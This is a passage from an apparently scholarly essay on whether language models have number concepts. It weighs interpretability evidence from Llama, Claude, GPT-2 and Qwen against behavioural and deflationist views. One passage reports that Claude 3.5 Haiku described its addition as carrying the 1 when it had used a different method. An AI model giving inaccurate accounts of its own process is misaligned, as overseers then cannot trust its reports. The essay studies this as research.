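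Their example of misapplication is a small transformer that another team trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Some of the model's mistakes implied streets that don't exist, and the team concluded that the model was far from having learned the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations. They traced the mistakes to a weak signal for the taxi's position, which got lost in noise on unusually long or diverted journeys.

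The number cases include possible examples of two of the other three, dormancy and outvoting. De Varda and colleagues found that models almost always got sums written in words wrong when they hardly used their digit circuit, which looks like dormancy. Outvoting seems to explain why Llama compared numbers like 9.8 and 9.11 more accurately when Transluce switched off its "Bible verse" neurons.

Queloz and Beckmann's arithmetic example of dormancy is a poor one, though. They cite Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Llama's heuristics respond only over limited ranges. But a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has nothing to contribute when the answer is 95, so it isn't a suitable mechanism that stayed inactive. Nikankin and colleagues also found more matching neurons, on average, for the questions the model got wrong, which is the opposite of what dormancy predicts.

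Llama's mistakes with months are harder to classify. Asked for the month 20 months after October, it can compute the right total, 30, and still fail to convert it into June. The diagnosis depends on how the researcher defines the task. The mechanism for addition is present, active and correct, but Llama may have no sound mechanism for counting months when the total is that large. A shortage of computation is also possible, and researchers could easily test for it by letting the model write down 30 before it names the month.

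A more general worry is that an account could protect any attribution if it held that a model's failures never show that it lacks a concept. Queloz and Beckmann avoid this by asking for evidence that the mechanism is present. One indicator they suggest is that researchers can decode the relevant structure from the model's hidden states. This is too lenient for numbers. Yuchi and colleagues' classifiers identified the larger of two numbers in mixed notation far more accurately than the models did in their own answers, but the classifiers, rather than the models, could have done the comparing.

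Failure can also be good evidence of absence without being proof. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or to lack a sound mechanism, and that it would fail a test 20 per cent of the time with the mechanism and 90 per cent of the time without it. After a failure, the probability that it has the mechanism is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18

If a better-designed test removes distractions such as an unfamiliar format and cuts the 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the probability after a failure drops to about 0.05. This makes matched prompts valuable even when nobody can look inside the model.

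Conversely, a model can succeed at a task without having the concept that its success suggests. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews reliably, partly by using actors' names. Replacing a name with one associated with the opposite opinion often changed the classification. Similarly, GPT-2's circuit for year spans correctly picks a later year for the end of a war, but it also picks a later year when the prompt calls for the start. In both cases, changing the prompt was enough to expose the problem, and internal evidence then showed which components were responsible.

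### Treating one circuit as the only one

Queloz and Beckmann warn against two further mistakes that researchers can make even with good internal evidence. The first, which they call the *localisation fallacy*, is to find a sound circuit for a task, see that it is inactive in some cases, and conclude that nothing sound produced the model's answers in those cases. This conclusion follows only if the circuit they found is the only sound one.

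The best evidence that Queloz and Beckmann cite against this assumption is a study of GPT-2 by Chen and colleagues. Chen's team searched for a small part of the network that could perform a task with all other connections masked, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, they found several circuits with little overlap. However, a circuit that can perform the task when the rest of the network is masked may do little in the intact model, so the study is better evidence that GPT-2 has spare routes than that it uses several at once.

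Llama still scored well above chance without the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found, so those neurons are not its only route to correct answers.

Queloz and Beckmann come close to making it themselves. They write that Llama performs all kinds of addition in "a circuit of just 28 neurons", and call the algorithm "truly general and reliable". The second description is also too strong, because the model often gets month questions wrong when the count runs past December.

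The same experiment shows that the inference can still be useful. With the 28 neurons switched off, Llama gets about three quarters of ordinary sums wrong, so a researcher who saw that they were inactive would have good reason to distrust the answer. De Varda and colleagues' models behaved much the same way when they hardly used their digit circuit. The localisation fallacy can therefore be a decent rule for prediction even though it is a mistake in deduction, and switching the circuit off shows how reliable the rule is.

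### Heuristics as parts of a method

The other mistake, the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, is to find that a model relies partly on a crude rule and conclude that it has no sound method. Queloz and Beckmann's counterexample is how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path roughly estimates the sum, another computes its exact last digit, and Claude needs both to get the answer.

The two paths can form a sound method, but whether they do depends on how often the estimate falls within 5 of the correct sum. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, about 1 estimate in 80 will miss by more than 5. With a standard deviation of 3, about 1 in 10 will. Anthropic's few worked examples don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

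A heuristic can also be as crude as it looks. Qwen3-4B, for example, seems to compare lengths by weighing two cues, the larger number and the larger unit. Combining these cues doesn't make the comparison precise, because they only push the model toward one answer or the other, whereas each of Claude's paths rules out answers that the other allows. To judge a heuristic, a researcher therefore has to know how the model combines it with everything else.

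Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from *sound circuitry*. These are mechanisms whose states reflect the structure of the task and which, if they controlled the output, would reliably meet a standard of correctness over a stated range of cases. They separate the *depth* of understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the mechanisms are, from its *hold*, which depends on how reliably the mechanisms control the output. Patchy answers could come from a shallow method with a firm hold or a deep method with a weak one, and it is hard to tell which from behaviour alone.

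The distinction is useful, but soundness comes in degrees and the definition sets no threshold. GPT-J gets about 80 per cent of two-digit sums right, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

### Adding correctly but missing a wrong sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, as schools teach, but it had used a different method. Queloz and Beckmann take this as a sign that a model's ability to explain a method can be separate from its ability to carry it out. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested for such a separation more thoroughly in *The Validation Gap*, studying whether models that can add also notice when a sum is wrong.

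Four small models read short word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and completed a statement about whether each solution was valid. Some solutions had an error in the sum, some in the final answer, and some had the same error in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Each faulty solution was paired with a correct version, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly.

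| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the right result every time they had to complete the sum themselves. So they could add 5 and 8, but they mostly accepted 16 as the answer if the solution repeated it.

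A model can detect the first two kinds of error without doing arithmetic, by checking whether the two numbers match. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that do this and called them *consistency heads*. One, in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two are the same, and weakly when they differ.

To test these heads, the researchers took solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the attention patterns of six heads with those from a solution whose two numbers didn't match. Qwen then detected far more of the errors, and patching a few such heads had a similar effect in the other models. This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict, but the researchers also multiplied the patched attention by between 3.1 and 3.4, which is outside its normal range. The patch makes the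 model respond as if the two numbers were different, and doesn't help it calculate that 5 and 8 don't make 16.

The heads can't be the whole explanation. A model that only checked for a match would treat 13 and 13 the same as 16 and 16, and would score zero in the last column. Phi-3-Mini's 41 per cent therefore suggests that it sometimes uses the correct sum as well. The researchers looked for circuits using only solutions with a single error, so they were likely to find the matching mechanism and miss any other. Their search method also only approximates the effect of patching and, as they acknowledge, may miss parts of a circuit.

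Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that the models check too early. The checking happens mostly in the middle layers, but linear probes could generally read the correct sum only from the higher layers. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, where the probes had some success in the middle layers. It was also the best at detecting repeated errors, as the explanation predicts, though this is just one model.

They then tried to repair this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the written sum to the layer 1 state at the second digit. Qwen processes 16 one digit at a time and predicts the next digit at each step, so by layer 22 the state at the 1 presumably encodes that the next digit should be 3. The repair makes that information available early enough to compare with the 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 per cent, which must mean percentage points if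 the repair closed the gap as the researchers say, and other errors were still detectable.

The repair also worked well in Phi-3-Mini and the other Qwen model, but not in Llama. This may be because Llama receives 16 as one token and so never predicts the second digit separately.

The repair is better evidence than copying in a correct answer from another prompt, since the model had computed the added information itself. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the failure looks like a shortage of computation, because the addition mechanism runs correctly but finishes after the check. The models are small and had to judge without writing out any working, so larger models may not have this problem. Even so, the failure shows that a model that can add may still be unable to notice a wrong sum.

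### When behaviour is all that counts

All of this assumes that whether a model has a concept depends partly on what happens inside it. On a *dispositional* view, to have a number concept is just to be disposed to behave suitably in enough cases, including untested ones. Interpretationists similarly attribute beliefs from patterns in a system's overall behaviour, without requiring a separate inner state for each belief. If either view is right, internal evidence can't overturn an attribution that behaviour fully supports.

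*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers) describes models as having "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that quasi-beliefs are defined just as interpretationists define beliefs, but that Chalmers offers this definition only as a stipulation. We could then say that Qwen quasi-believes that 60 is more than 10, and leave open whether it has any real beliefs.

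These views would settle the dispute over whether a model that uses heuristics can "really" add, because any model that gives the right sums over a wide enough range would count as able to add. On these views, Qwen's perfect score on pairs of two-digit numbers would also be enough to show that it can compare them.

These views are less help when behaviour is mixed, as when a model adds well in digits and badly in words. A dispositionalist has to decide how much success, in how many formats, is enough, and no experiment can settle that. The views also do not bear on claims about how a model gets its answers. The claim that Llama counts round a circle of months is about a process, so Feucht and colleagues' patches are evidence against it whatever it takes to have a concept of a month.

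Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* contains the classic argument that internals matter. Block imagines a machine that holds sensible replies to everything a person could type in an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's contributions make sense. At each turn the machine finds the conversations that begin with what has been said so far, picks one and types its next sentence. Although its replies are always sensible, Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in them belongs to the programmers.

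Block argues that such a machine only has to be logically possible, since the behaviourist is making a claim about what intelligence is. This answers the objection that the machine is impossible because there are too many conversations. Block assumes 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which gives 10^1,500 hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The later paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

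A language model could easily memorise every two-digit sum, but a table for pairs of six-digit numbers would need 810 billion entries (900,000²), about a hundred for each parameter in an 8-billion-parameter model. If such a model reliably adds random six-digit numbers, we can rule out a complete table without looking inside the model, but not shortcuts that need less memory.

Block's argument excludes only one kind of processing. Block says it would be chauvinist to deny that Martians are intelligent because their minds work differently from ours, but does not fully explain what the look-up machine lacks beyond a certain "richness", so it is hard to say what the argument implies about Claude. Claude's path for last digits resembles a table, but a table of at most 100 entries that Claude can reuse in every sum is very different from the look-up machine's, which has a separate entry for each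 conversation.

Block also considers a behaviourist who talks about capacities instead of dispositions. Llama-2 nearly always named the second number when the notations were mixed, but this preference might have masked a capacity to compare them. Block points out that setting aside interfering factors usually means dividing a system into inner components, which a behaviourist can't accept. For Llama-2 this division isn't needed, because Yuchi and colleagues removed the preference just by adding more examples to the prompt.

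### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers often judge models unfairly by treating human cognition as the standard. One form of this bias, *auxiliary oversight*, is taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else caused the failure. They cite Hu and Frank's research on grammar, in which models often seemed more competent when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when they asked the models which sentence was better. The same approach would suit the comparisons in mixed notation.

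Their other form of bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't do things as people do. They argue, for example, that a model with a general method for addition would be competent at it however much the method differed from ours, whereas a model that used a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't be, because it couldn't cope with new ones. On this view, the absence of carrying alone wouldn't show that Claude or GPT-J can't add. It is still open whether their methods are general enough, which is the more important question about the bag of heuristics.

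It is difficult to decide which causes of failure count as auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause lies in parts of the system that also explain its successes. Llama has to convert a total into a month even when it answers correctly, so by this test its errors in converting large totals are a real limit on its ability to count months. A preference for the second number contributes nothing to a correct comparison, so it is auxiliary.

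They think looking inside a model is the most direct way to identify auxiliary factors, but warn that a feature or circuit researchers find there may contribute little to the model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

Harding offers a way to decide whether a model uses the information in a hidden state h. The researcher first finds the plausible probes, g, that can read the property from such states, then looks for a change, a, that makes all of them less certain:

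H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probe's prediction is. If the change affects nothing else in the state and the model then does worse, the model was using the information. GPT-J's number helix comes close to passing this test, since removing it hurt performance about as much as removing the whole state. The codes that Marjieh and colleagues found behind similarity ratings have passed only the earlier test of containing information.

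Polyphony, in which several mechanisms can do the same task, makes it hard to interpret tests that remove part of a model. Queloz and Beckmann describe how backup heads in later layers of GPT-2 take over when researchers suppress a head that copies names. A model can therefore use some information and still do well without it. Hanna and colleagues removed the two main directions representing years from GPT-2 and saw little change, which could mean that the model wasn't using those directions or that something else compensated.

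Harding's conditions also don't determine whether a state represents a number's size or just its first digit, since the two are closely related. They do settle whether Qwen could misrepresent a number, even though it made no mistakes, because Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. When Hindupur and colleagues patched in the magnitude of 60, Qwen treated a 3 as the larger number.

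*Deflationists* deny that concepts of this kind apply to language models. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model's words have no meaning because the model can't have the right kinds of intentions, though people can still learn truths from them. On this view, a model that writes 95 doesn't mean ninety-five, so we shouldn't ask whether it has a number concept. Nor would we ask whether Llama grasps quantity when it answers correctly in digits and wrongly in words. The experimental results would still hold, and we would still need to explain why words lead to errors.

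Queloz and Beckmann reply that everyone needs to distinguish understanding from its absence. A doctor who consults a model has to know whether to trust its diagnosis, and "matrix multiplication" describes good and bad diagnoses equally well. They argue that a doctor who distinguishes pattern-matching that follows the structure of a disease from pattern-matching that doesn't is still using the concept of understanding, under another name.

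The number cases support part of this reply. Researchers do need to distinguish a model that compares magnitudes from one that compares first digits, because the two will fail on different questions. But they can describe that difference entirely in terms of procedures, patches and predicted errors, so a deflationist can accept it without calling either procedure a concept.
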